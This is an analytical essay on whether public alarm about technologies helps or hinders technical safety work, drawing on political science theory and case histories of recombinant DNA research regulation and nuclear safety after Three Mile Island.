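# Does public alarm about a technology help or hinder technical safety work?

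## The question and how to measure an answer

Public alarm about a technology is a rapid rise in public fear of it, visible in polls, news coverage or political activity. Technical safety work is research and engineering meant to make the technology itself less likely to cause harm. Over the past fifty years, the public has been alarmed about gene splicing, nuclear power, medical scanners, genetically modified crops, nanotechnology, laboratory work on dangerous pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). Political scientists, lawyers and economists disagree about what this fear achieves. Some think it gives governments a rare chance to act on dangers they had neglected, while others think it sends money and attention to the wrong places. Most of their evidence concerns pollution, chemicals and the media, and little of it tracks whether money reaches the people who do technical safety work.

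Suppose an electric bicycle catches fire while charging and burns out a block of flats. Within a fortnight the story leads the news, tenants petition their landlords and a councillor proposes banning the bicycles from buildings. These reactions are public alarm. An engineer at the battery firm who redesigns the pack so that one overheating cell cannot ignite its neighbours is doing technical safety work. A colleague who drafts a longer warning leaflet is not, and neither is the councillor, although the ban might well prevent fires. Within research, *Dangerous Science* (Rozell, 2020) urges scientists to rely less on added safety and security measures and more on inherently safer techniques that reach the same goal. The redesigned pack fits that advice better than a fireproof charging cupboard would.

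### Fear as an opening

Research on how problems reach governments gives a more hopeful account. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. In the first stage, a bad condition exists, but only some experts or interest groups worry about it. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, who also become euphorically confident that the country can fix the problem soon. In the third, people learn what a fix would cost, and that the problem often comes from something that benefits someone, as smog comes from driving. In the fourth, people become discouraged, avoid the subject or get bored, and another issue takes its place. By the last stage, public attention has gone, but the agencies and programmes founded during the alarm almost always persist. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity,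 an anti-poverty agency that continued after the public lost interest in poverty, though with far less money than its work required.

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied the shocks that start such cycles, which he calls focusing events. These are sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers notice a problem and often press for solutions. He found that some lead to more policy change than others. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, while the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results in a field that was already polarised.

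*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea by coding 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the US federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation. Activity in a policy area peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood compared activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. So organisational activity seems to outlast public concern. These counts don't show whether the activity improves safety, and Peters and Hogwood themselves repeat the old complaint that reorganisation rearranges agencies without changing what they do. A government that was growing for other reasons would also show more activity after a given peak than before it.

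They also noticed that Downs does not make clear whether the public discovers the cost before or after the government responds. If the public discovers it afterwards, the alarm has already produced programmes with staff and budgets, which remain when people lose interest. If the discovery comes first, the alarm may pass and leave nothing behind.

### Fear as misdirection

Those who hold the opposing view agree that alarm moves governments but doubt that it moves them towards the right things. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind. In what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade, someone voices a fear, people who know little about the matter treat it as evidence and pass it on, and others who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval.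 Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall and so more believable. Early reports can tip the process either way, so the same facts may lead to a national panic or to no reaction at all. A policy adopted in the panic can survive later evidence against it, because anyone who objects alone becomes unpopular and changes little.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old waterway that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. Between 1978 and 1980, reports of illness there became national news, President Carter declared an emergency, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and they treat the episode as a very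 expensive error.

Later evidence complicates that verdict. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) examined births around 154 sites in five states, not including New York. After a cleanup, birth defects among babies whose mothers lived within 2,000 metres of the site fell by 20 to 25 per cent, relative to babies born a little further out. The public may therefore have been wrong about Love Canal and still have obtained a law that protected children elsewhere. The critics care most about a separate question, which is whether the same billions would have protected more people if Congress had spent them on something else.

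Stephen Breyer published *Breaking the Vicious Circle* in 1993, shortly before he joined the US Supreme Court. According to a review by Zubler (1994), the book argues that the public overestimates certain risks and Congress responds with strict but haphazard laws. Regulators then have to fill gaps in the science with assumptions, which makes their decisions look arbitrary. The public trusts them less and becomes more afraid, and the circle starts again. One of Breyer's examples is a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, where the last stage of cleanup cost $9.3 million. It made the soil safe for a child to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70, but the site was a swamp where no children ate soil. Another is a set of sewage rules that would save one life every five years but cause two extra cancer deaths a year by giving operators a reason to burn the waste. Sunstein (2014), in *From Technocrat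 to Democrat*, summarizes Breyer's thesis as a claim that the government spends too much on small problems and too little on large ones.

In Breyer's figures, the cost of a rule per life saved ranges from about $100,000 for fire protection in aircraft cabins to $4.2 billion for one hazardous-waste rule. Kuran and Sunstein use similar comparisons but refer readers to a sceptical treatment of them by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. Zubler accepts Breyer's economics but thinks he underrates ordinary people, because workers judge the risks of their own jobs fairly accurately.

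Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, applies the argument to new technology, chiefly the internet. He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. It is fueled by "threat inflation", rhetoric that exaggerates the harm. Unlike Breyer, Thierer objects to the resulting rules because he thinks societies mostly learn to live with a technology by experiment and adjustment, and a rule written before any harm occurs cuts that learning short. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) restates the position more bluntly, arguing that the future needs protection from the law and citing Sunstein on lawmakers who legislate out of fear.

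The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Kuran and Sunstein grant that campaigns of alarm often do good by "overcoming public torpor", and Downs never assumed that enthusiasm solves a problem. The camps largely measure different things, since Downs and Birkland ask whether the government acts, while Breyer, Kuran and Sunstein ask whether the action goes where the danger is. Both camps could therefore find support in an alarm that raised every budget but didn't help the battery engineer.

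### How alarm reaches the engineers, or fails to

Public budgets are the most direct route from public alarm to more safety work. Frightened voters press legislators, who approve money that an agency passes to laboratories. This can fail if the agency spends the money on inspectors' cars or an advertising campaign instead. Recruitment works more slowly. Students and mid-career engineers hear about a problem, decide it matters and train for it. This takes years, and it adds no safety work if no employer has opened a post by the time they finish.

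Some shoppers who have read about battery fires will also pay extra for a bicycle that is less likely to catch fire, which gives the manufacturer a commercial reason to fund the redesign, provided that buyers can tell a safe battery pack from an unsafe one. Workers exert similar pressure by demanding higher wages for jobs they believe to be risky. A 1991 article in the policy magazine *Regulation* put these extra wages at more than $100 billion a year. But as Kuran and Sunstein point out, wages follow perceived danger, and a firm can lower that perception by reassuring people as well as by making the work safer.

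Liability also gives a firm a reason to prevent harm, because the firm expects to pay for it. After Love Canal, the chemical company's parent settled with most residents for $20 million, and in the 1990s with New York State for $98 million and the federal government for $129 million. But if juries respond to fear more than to proven injury, the firm learns little about which design to change. Rules that require testing avoid some of this vagueness. When the law forbids the sale of a battery until it has passed a test, the manufacturer hires people to run the test and sends packs that fail back to the designers. How much this improves safety depends on how closely the test resembles the way batteries actually catch fire.

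Alarm can also reduce safety work. The most common suspicion is that it causes crowding out, where technical safety work falls because money, staff or attention went to something else the alarm produced. For example, the battery engineer spends the spring preparing her employer's testimony for the council, and the new pack is delayed by a year. Kuran and Sunstein describe the same effect in government, which calms the public by taking resources from programmes that address verifiable dangers. Crowding out is hard to see from outside because total activity labelled "safety" may be rising at the same time.

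Backlash is organised political resistance to safety measures, provoked by the alarm or by those who raised it. Bicycle couriers who would lose their living under the ban might form an association that then opposes the battery test too. The press can supply them with material. The environmental writer Donella Meadows described a routine in which reporters first inflate a scare, then look for doubters and write about the disagreement, and finally drop the subject.

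Relocation is the movement of research or production to places with looser rules or less hostile publics. It requires a difference between places, which alarm readily creates. Kuran and Sunstein note how differently countries treat the same risk, with nuclear power popular in France and unpopular in the United States. This difference gives firms a reason to move, but it isn't evidence that any did. If the battery factory leaves, the engineer's job may move with it, or the new owners may decide they don't need an engineer.

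A symbolic rule shows concern but does not require, fund or check anything that lowers the risk. For example, the council might require every bicycle shop to display a fire-safety pledge. Politicians gain from such measures because the public sees them act. The political scientist Murray Edelman went further, suggesting, in Cahn's summary, that effective elites stir up anxiety in order to calm it. Kiesling's *How Fear Affects Policy* gives the example of security equipment bought at great public expense although it raises many false alarms and is easy to fool. Even a symbolic rule that costs almost nothing may do harm if it uses up the public pressure that would have led to a real one.

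### The safety share

Since several of these routes can operate at once, the sum of their effects needs a measure. The simplest is the amount spent on technical safety work, S. A second is the safety share, which divides that amount by all spending on developing the technology, T:

safety share = S / T

The amount spent on safety and its share of total spending can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical industry, total spending is 1,000, of which 50 goes to safety. If publicity around an alarm attracts both investors and safety money, safety spending rises, but its share falls if total spending grows proportionally faster. If the alarm instead drives investors away and the safety budget stays the same, safety's share rises without any increase in safety spending.

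| | Safety spending (S) | Total spending (T) | Safety share (S/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Investors rush in | 100 | 4,000 | 2.5% |
| Investors flee | 50 | 500 | 10% |

In the first future, safety spending doubles but its share halves, because total spending quadruples. In the second, the share doubles without any extra safety work, because total spending halves. In general, the share is multiplied by the growth factor of S divided by the growth factor of T, which is 2/4 in the first case and 1/0.5 in the second.

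Which figure matters more depends on the kind of danger. Some safety problems can be solved once for everybody, for example by finding a battery chemistry that does not burn. For these, the 100 is good news whatever the rest of the industry spends. When every new product brings its own hazards, safety work has to keep pace with development, and a falling share means that more hazards go unexamined. The alarm may have made the industry that shrank to 500 less dangerous simply because it builds less, but that is not an effect on technical safety work.

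Both figures also omit effects outside the industry. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that every course, including inaction, creates some risk. People who give up electric bicycles, for example, may switch to motorcycles. Both figures depend on honest bookkeeping too. A company can raise S by filing its warning leaflets under "safety research", so counts of engineers and of the tests they have run are a useful check.

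### Separating the alarm from the accident and from the trend

Suppose safety spending did rise after an alarm. It is tempting to credit the alarm, and there are two common ways to be wrong.

Many public alarms begin with an accident that also gives engineers new information. After a battery fire, for example, investigators learn which part failed first and at what temperature, and the manufacturer might have redesigned the pack even if no newspaper had covered the fire. To isolate the effect of alarm, one would need cases of alarm without an accident, or accidents that few people heard about. The 2011 outcry over engineered bird flu is a case of the first kind, since Rozell recounts that it followed a scientist's conference talk and not an outbreak. Where no such case is available, the content of the new safety work offers a clue. Engineers responding to the accident will work on the part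 that failed. If they work on a different danger raised in the headlines, the alarm is more probably the cause.

The other mistake is to overlook a trend. If an industry's safety spending was 40, 50 and 60 in the three years before an alarm and 70 in the year after, the increase only continues the earlier trend. If spending had reached 90 instead, there would be 20 left to explain. Love Canal has a milder form of this problem. The Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting a law on waste sites before the publicity of 1978, though Kuran and Sunstein judge that the publicity was crucial to its passage. Downs thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than by the time it does. If so, improvement may often be under way before an alarm begins.

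Thierer warns that coming before an event does not make something its cause. He is criticizing people who blame video games for violence, but the warning applies equally to anyone who blames a scare for an industry's decline.

The usual remedy is a comparison group, as in the Superfund study. Mothers close to the waste sites smoked more and were less likely to have a degree than those further away, so simply comparing the two groups would have mixed the effect of the waste with that of poverty or smoking. Comparing infant health near the sites before and after the clean-up would have included any general change in infant health. Currie and colleagues therefore subtracted the change in the far group from the change in the near group, a method economists call difference in differences. It works if infant health would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the clean-up.

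The far group for an alarm would be a similar technology that caused no alarm, or the same technology in a country where people stayed calm. Good matches are scarce because news crosses borders and frightened regulators copy one another. Currie and colleagues also had data on 621,409 births, whereas there have been only a handful of alarms about technology. With so few cases, much depends on more modest evidence, such as the budgets officials drafted before the scare and their recorded reasons for changing them.

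## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

Gene splicing alarmed scientists, then a city council and then Congress, although it had not hurt anyone. This makes it a useful first case, because the effects of alarm can't be confused with the effects of an accident. The safety work that followed came either from the alarm or from research already under way.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes how researchers open a small loop of bacterial DNA, add a gene from another species and return the loop to a bacterium, which copies the new gene whenever it divides. The added DNA makes up less than a thousandth of the total, so researchers were not producing equal mixtures of two species. Biologists wanted the technique for studying genes and for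 making scarce proteins such as insulin. But their usual host was *Escherichia coli*, or E. coli, which lives in the human gut. Nobody knew how far a gene for a toxin, a gene for antibiotic resistance or a gene from a tumour virus might spread if a laboratory strain carrying it escaped.

### Alarm among the scientists

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, an instructor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard that Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into E. coli. The virus causes cancer in hamster cells, and Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). He telephoned Berg, who consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment.

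Pollack had some reason to doubt that a laboratory would contain such bacteria. Donald Fredrickson later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most of this research. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) describes scientists of the time handling viruses on open benches and sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth. Many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous germs. But several million people had already received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and specialists who met in January 1973 saw no sign that it had changed their cancer rates, though a firm answer needed a fuller study.

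By that summer a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different species. Participants at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg's committee published a letter calling on scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The committee also asked the NIH to set up an advisory group on the hazards and called for an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

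The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, spent three and a half days arguing over which experiments were dangerous and how to contain them. James Watson, who had helped write the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the last morning, with four or five people voting against, the participants agreed to resume most experiments under safeguards matched to the estimated risk and to keep deferring a few. The full moratorium had lasted about seven months.

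### City hall and Congress

Until 1976, the people frightened by recombinant DNA were mostly experts. The public became frightened that year, as the NIH was turning the Asilomar agreement into guidelines. The guidelines, issued in June, prohibited some experiments and assigned the others to one of four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, matched an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed only inward, and in a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. Universities that ignored the guidelines risked losing their NIH funding.

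Harvard was among the universities that wanted to do P3 work, and its home city, Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had other quarrels with Harvard, and Time's *Doomsday* presents the affair partly as a chance for him to pursue them. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It also appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

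The Cambridge case fits poorly with Breyer's view that frightened publics produce haphazard laws. The council acted out of alarm and perhaps spite, but it gave seven laypeople time to learn the subject, and they reached much the same answer as the specialists. This delayed higher-containment experiments at two universities by half a year.

The guidelines applied only to scientists with NIH money, and a federal committee concluded in March 1977 that existing law could not cover everyone else. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year and more than 100 witnesses testified, but no bill reached the floor of either house. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress, gave three reasons in its 1981 report *Impacts of Applied Genetics*: the NIH had broadened its advisory committee, new evidence had persuaded many scientists that the risks were smaller than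 they had feared, and scientists had lobbied hard against the stricter bills. Lobbyists circulated reassuring research as soon as they could get it, some of it still in draft. The lobbying fits the definition of backlash, although it came from the profession that had first raised the alarm.

The rules then loosened quickly. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted some altogether. It also required public members on the local committees that oversaw the work. By the end of 1980 scientists could do about 85 per cent of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and about 97 per cent needed no federal registration or review. The advisory committee survived, much as Downs would have predicted, and Fredrickson notes that it held its forty-second meeting in February 1990.

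### The safety work that followed

The closest equivalent to a safety redesign was a weaker bacterium. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted the idea at Asilomar as "biological containment", and one group of participants worked late that night designing a safer virus to carry genes. Researchers then developed strains of E. coli that depended on nutrients scarce outside the laboratory and were sensitive to sunlight and bile. The NIH wanted data on how well the bacteria survived before it approved a strain for this purpose.

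The guidelines required such strains for certain riskier experiments, which gave biologists who wanted to do those experiments a strong reason to help develop the strains or wait for them. The rule therefore produced engineering as well as paperwork. The public deserves little credit for the idea, though, because Brenner spoke more than a year before the Cambridge hearings. Public pressure had a clearer effect on how long the strict rules lasted. The NIH published a proposal to relax them in September 1977, but two rounds of comment and two public hearings delayed the change until December 1978.

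The case for relaxing the restrictions relied heavily on a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where the NIH assembled specialists in infectious disease. They agreed that E. coli K-12, the strain most laboratories used, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who had supported the moratorium and urged tighter restrictions in 1974, reached a similar conclusion from his own experiments.

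Some of this evidence had been available two years earlier. Two British researchers told the Asilomar meeting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria, and one of the working groups had made similar calculations. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the NIH's first advisory committee had no experts in epidemiology or infectious disease, although one member knew E. coli well. More such specialists at the start might have prevented a year or two of unnecessary containment.

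The best-known experiment of the period tested a version of Pollack's worry. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH examined whether E. coli carrying the genes of a mouse tumour virus could infect animals. They reported in 1979 that mice given the live bacteria did not catch the virus. The result came too late to explain the relaxation of 1978 but in time for the revision of January 1980, which moved most experiments with K-12 to the lowest containment level. Talbot says risk-assessment experiments provided part of the scientific support for the changes.

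The historian Susan Wright has criticised how scientists chose these tests. A column in the environmental magazine Grist quotes the transcript of a planning meeting at which one participant admitted that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would be politically unwise. Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". According to the column, some test animals did develop tumours, and the researchers never published those results in a major journal. The column is partisan, but the quotations point to a real weakness. Scientists who feared a restrictive law wanted a reassuring result, and tests on a feeble strain are little guide to what would happen with a dangerous one. Their general conclusion has still held up. *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, from the National Library of Medicine, observes that three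 decades of this research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic pathogen.

The NIH made risk assessment a formal programme only in 1979, after public interest had peaked and the main relaxation had taken effect. It published a plan that year, held a workshop in 1980 and updated the plan in 1981 and 1982. Talbot describes the programme but gives no budget, so its effect on safety's share of spending is unknown. Total spending on recombinant DNA was certainly growing. The technique spread to thousands of laboratories, and Genentech, one of the first companies to use it commercially, began business in 1976, the year of the Cambridge moratorium. Safety's share therefore fell unless spending on risk research grew as fast as the total.

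Reviewers sometimes caught real problems. One application to the NIH committee did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a powerful nerve poison. A member who knew the species told the others, and they turned the application down. An agency that only collected signed promises would have missed the omission.

The system was less impressive in ordinary laboratories. A science writer who spent three months in one in 1976 found sloppy procedures and young researchers who thought it "almost chic" not to know the rules. By 1981 the authorities knew of three violations, none of which had threatened anyone's health. The Office of Technology Assessment drew no firm conclusion from this, because the low number could mean either that most people complied or that most violations went unnoticed.

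Control over companies was weaker still. They could register their safety committees with the NIH, and 51 had done so by 1983, but the NIH could not punish those that broke the guidelines. Patricia King, a lawyer on its advisory committee, complained that the arrangement brought the benefits of neither regulation nor freedom. The guidelines were nearly symbolic for companies, but companies had other reasons to comply. A court would probably have used the guidelines to judge whether a firm had been negligent, and pharmaceutical companies already took similar precautions to keep their products pure.

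Fredrickson estimated that the controversy also took between a third and a half of his working hours from 1976 to 1978, while he was running the NIH. Researchers had worried about money from the start. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) recounts how Francis Black of Yale told the January 1973 meeting that safety precautions would inevitably reduce the number of research grants. Black thought that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer. Watson disagreed and said that the National Cancer Institute should either pay for safety or declare the viruses harmless. Black predicted crowding out in reverse, with safety taking money from research, but he spoke before the guidelines existed, so his prediction does not show that this happened.

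### Delay and relocation

One example of relocation is that of Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist whose team was trying to make human insulin in bacteria. In August 1978 they flew to England with what Gilbert called a laboratory in a kit and worked for a month at Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment. The attempt, labelled "It wasn't human insulin" in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*, failed because a tube was contaminated.

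Accounts differ on why Gilbert's group went to Porton Down. The Harvard Crimson (1978) attributed the trip to Britain's less stringent regulations. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert says they went because Porton Down had a P4 laboratory they could use. They changed all their clothes, showered on the way in and out and had gas masks to hand, so it seems unlikely that they went to escape strict rules. The website's summary attributes the trip to the moratorium, but that had ended more than three years earlier. A shortage of suitable laboratories in the United States seems at least as likely a cause as any difference in law. The NIH was still converting old germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland when Time wrote about the controversy.

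Gilbert's team also spent a year in MIT's P3 laboratory because Harvard had not finished its own, The Harvard Crimson reported in November 1978. The move must have been inconvenient, but it didn't stop the research. In July the team got bacteria to produce the rat precursor of insulin.

Researchers at Genentech made human insulin in bacteria that same August, as Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* recounts. They worked in California and used synthesized genes. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, so the more important gap in regulation may have been between American universities and American firms.

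Work on hepatitis B is better evidence of a national disadvantage. Two European groups gained a head start of about a year while the US guidelines prohibited copying the virus's genes in bacteria. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that some European companies could use species of bacteria that Americans could not, and that some pharmaceutical companies lost time building better containment facilities. It calls the information "scanty" and does not estimate how much was lost in total. A year could matter for work that might lead to a vaccine, but these examples show only a temporary lead on particular projects, not American laboratories moving abroad.

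Scientists also had less to gain by moving abroad. An international survey in July 1979 found that 28 countries had their own guidelines or used another country's, and many had adapted the American or British ones.

### The narrow question

Critics' deeper complaint about Asilomar was that scientists had defined the problem in a way that let them keep control of it. Berg drew up the final invitation list, and the organisers said in advance that the meeting would cover scientific issues, not ethical ones. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People distributed an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique wisely on their own and asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The signatories included respected geneticists, but the meeting did not formally discuss the letter. Science for the People later argued in *Dealing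 With Experts* that the eventual uses of recombinant DNA were probably a graver threat than laboratory accidents.

Fredrickson's history, although sympathetic to the organisers, lends the critics some support. On the third evening a panel of lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government inspectors. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to reach agreement the next day, to show the world they could finish what they had started. The NIH then took charge of the rules, although its main job was to promote biomedical research. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called that an irreconcilable conflict of interest. At first, the advisory committee that drafted the guidelines included only scientists. Its task was to make the research safe enough to proceed, and it had no remit to decide whether the research should proceed at all.

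In defence of the organisers, the Office of Technology Assessment argued that a leak from a laboratory was the more immediate danger, while questions about altering human beings were perhaps premature. Biologists were impatient to use the technique, and a long public debate might have tempted some of them to ignore the moratorium. Congress had a chance to reopen the moral questions in 1977, but its main bills still assumed that the research would continue. Berg had paid some attention to those questions. He had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass about the social consequences of genetics and invited Richard Roblin, who had written about gene therapy, to the January 1973 meeting.

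This defence is more convincing about safety than about democracy. Scientists can test whether a weakened bacterium survives outside a laboratory, and by concentrating on that question they got usable results within a few years. An inquiry into whether people should redesign living things would probably not have produced a safer strain of E. coli. But the public also had a legitimate interest in that wider question, which was still unsettled when companies began to alter farm crops.

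Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary with a much wider programme, covering biological weapons, research on dangerous pathogens, artificial intelligence and synthetic cells. The organisers had accepted much of the old criticism about who should take part, and they invited many people from outside biology. The wider programme made their task harder than Berg's, because no single set of laboratory precautions could address all of these concerns.

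## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Unlike the recombinant DNA scare, the alarm over Three Mile Island followed an accident. A reactor at the Pennsylvania nuclear power station partly melted, and people across the country were frightened within days. Engineers also learned from the accident, which makes it harder to tell the effects of fear from the effects of what they learned. But the records for nuclear power are better than those for gene splicing, and include research budgets, patents and counts of emergency shutdowns.

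### The accident and the inquiry

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps at one of Three Mile Island's two reactors stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept producing heat, and a relief valve opened to let off the rising pressure, then stuck open. The instruments showed the valve as closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam, and they had no gauge showing whether water still covered the fuel. They thought the system was about to overfill, so they cut back the emergency water. The fuel overheated and part of it melted.

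The Three Mile Island accident released very little radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average extra dose at about 1 millirem for the 2 million people around the plant, compared with about 6 millirem for a chest X-ray. Later studies found no detectable health effects. People living nearby could not know this at the time. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people fled.

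President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission blamed people more than equipment. It found that the operators had been poorly prepared, that the control room was confusing, and that the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had come to assume that plants were safe enough. It called for better training, an overhaul of the NRC and a programme through which the industry would set and police its own standards.

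### New rules and an industry watchdog

The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up a long action plan. In November 1980 the agency sent utilities *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (NUREG-0737), which listed the items its commissioners had approved so far, with deadlines. Over the following years, plants fitted more reliable relief valves and backup water supplies, improved their control-room instruments and rehearsed emergencies several times a year. At least two NRC inspectors came to work full-time at each plant.

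Much of this work dealt directly with what had gone wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also lists drug and alcohol checks on plant workers among the changes, though these are less clearly connected to the stuck valve. The agency did try to separate important items from trivial ones, and its table of the plan's contents ranks them by safety priority and has a category for issues it dropped. Breyer's picture of frightened regulators treating small and large dangers alike is therefore only partly accurate here.

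Training was harder to fix. A panel of experts consulted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expected limited benefits from one proposal, reviews of operator training, because each utility would judge whether its own training was adequate. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue rules or guidance on training within twelve months, but the agency did not issue a binding rule until 1993. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training* calls the outcome a success, but adds that the NRC needed some prodding from a public interest group and the courts. The most intense public fear had passed by then, and it took organised campaigners to hold the agency to a promise Congress had made in the aftermath of that fear.

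Utilities had meanwhile set up their own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). One of its founders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that many people in the industry had realised by April and May 1979 that they were equating safety with obeying regulations. INPO's board accredited its first training programmes in August 1983, at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. INPO also sends staff from other plants to review each station. If they find a serious weakness, INPO formally notifies the plant that it needs to improve, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

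INPO has no legal powers, so a utility could in principle ignore it. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, attributes its influence to numerical grades, pressure from other companies and the effect of its assessments on insurance rates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* notes that it was unusual for an industry to give such a body authority over its members.

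Utilities founded INPO partly out of fear of the public. Camacho (2026) explains in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that they believed one accident could ruin all of them. This belief gives each utility a reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants even when nobody is protesting, an effect of alarm that would not appear in any research budget.

The industry's self-policing through INPO may be weakening. As of April 2026, every American utility with a nuclear plant belonged to INPO, but only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. The NRC was also planning fewer inspections, which its chair, Ho Nieh, justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is reasonable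 for utilities that have worked with INPO for decades, but less convincing for start-ups that have never built a reactor and do not belong to INPO.

### The method that the accident rescued

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a reactor will have a serious accident, including kinds that have never happened. They first list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each occurs. They then work out which safety systems would have to respond and what would happen if some of them failed.

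Analysts estimate the chance that a system fails by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that breaks the failure into smaller ones. If a plant has two pumps and needs only one, both must fail for the system to fail, but if it needs both, a fault in either is enough. The analysts put in failure rates from experience, combine them up the tree and multiply the result by the frequency of the starting event. Finally, they estimate how much radioactive material would escape in each case and whom it would harm.

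Suppose that a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years and has two backup pumps, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses all cooling once in 100,000 years:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

But suppose also that, one time in 1,000, a maintenance crew has left both pumps out of action. The frequency becomes:

0.1 × (0.0001 + 0.001) = 0.00011 per year

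A single shared mistake makes the accident eleven times as likely, raising its frequency to about once in 9,000 years. At Three Mile Island, the backup pumps failed to deliver water because of a faulty maintenance procedure.

In the 1960s, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year, according to a 2016 history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recognised that the numbers were absurdly low and did not publish the study.

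Public opposition helped produce a better study. Protest against nuclear plants was growing by 1970, when Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished study. The commission refused but promised a new one. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led it with Saul Levine of the commission's staff. The new study took three years and cost $3 million, and the final version appeared in 1975.

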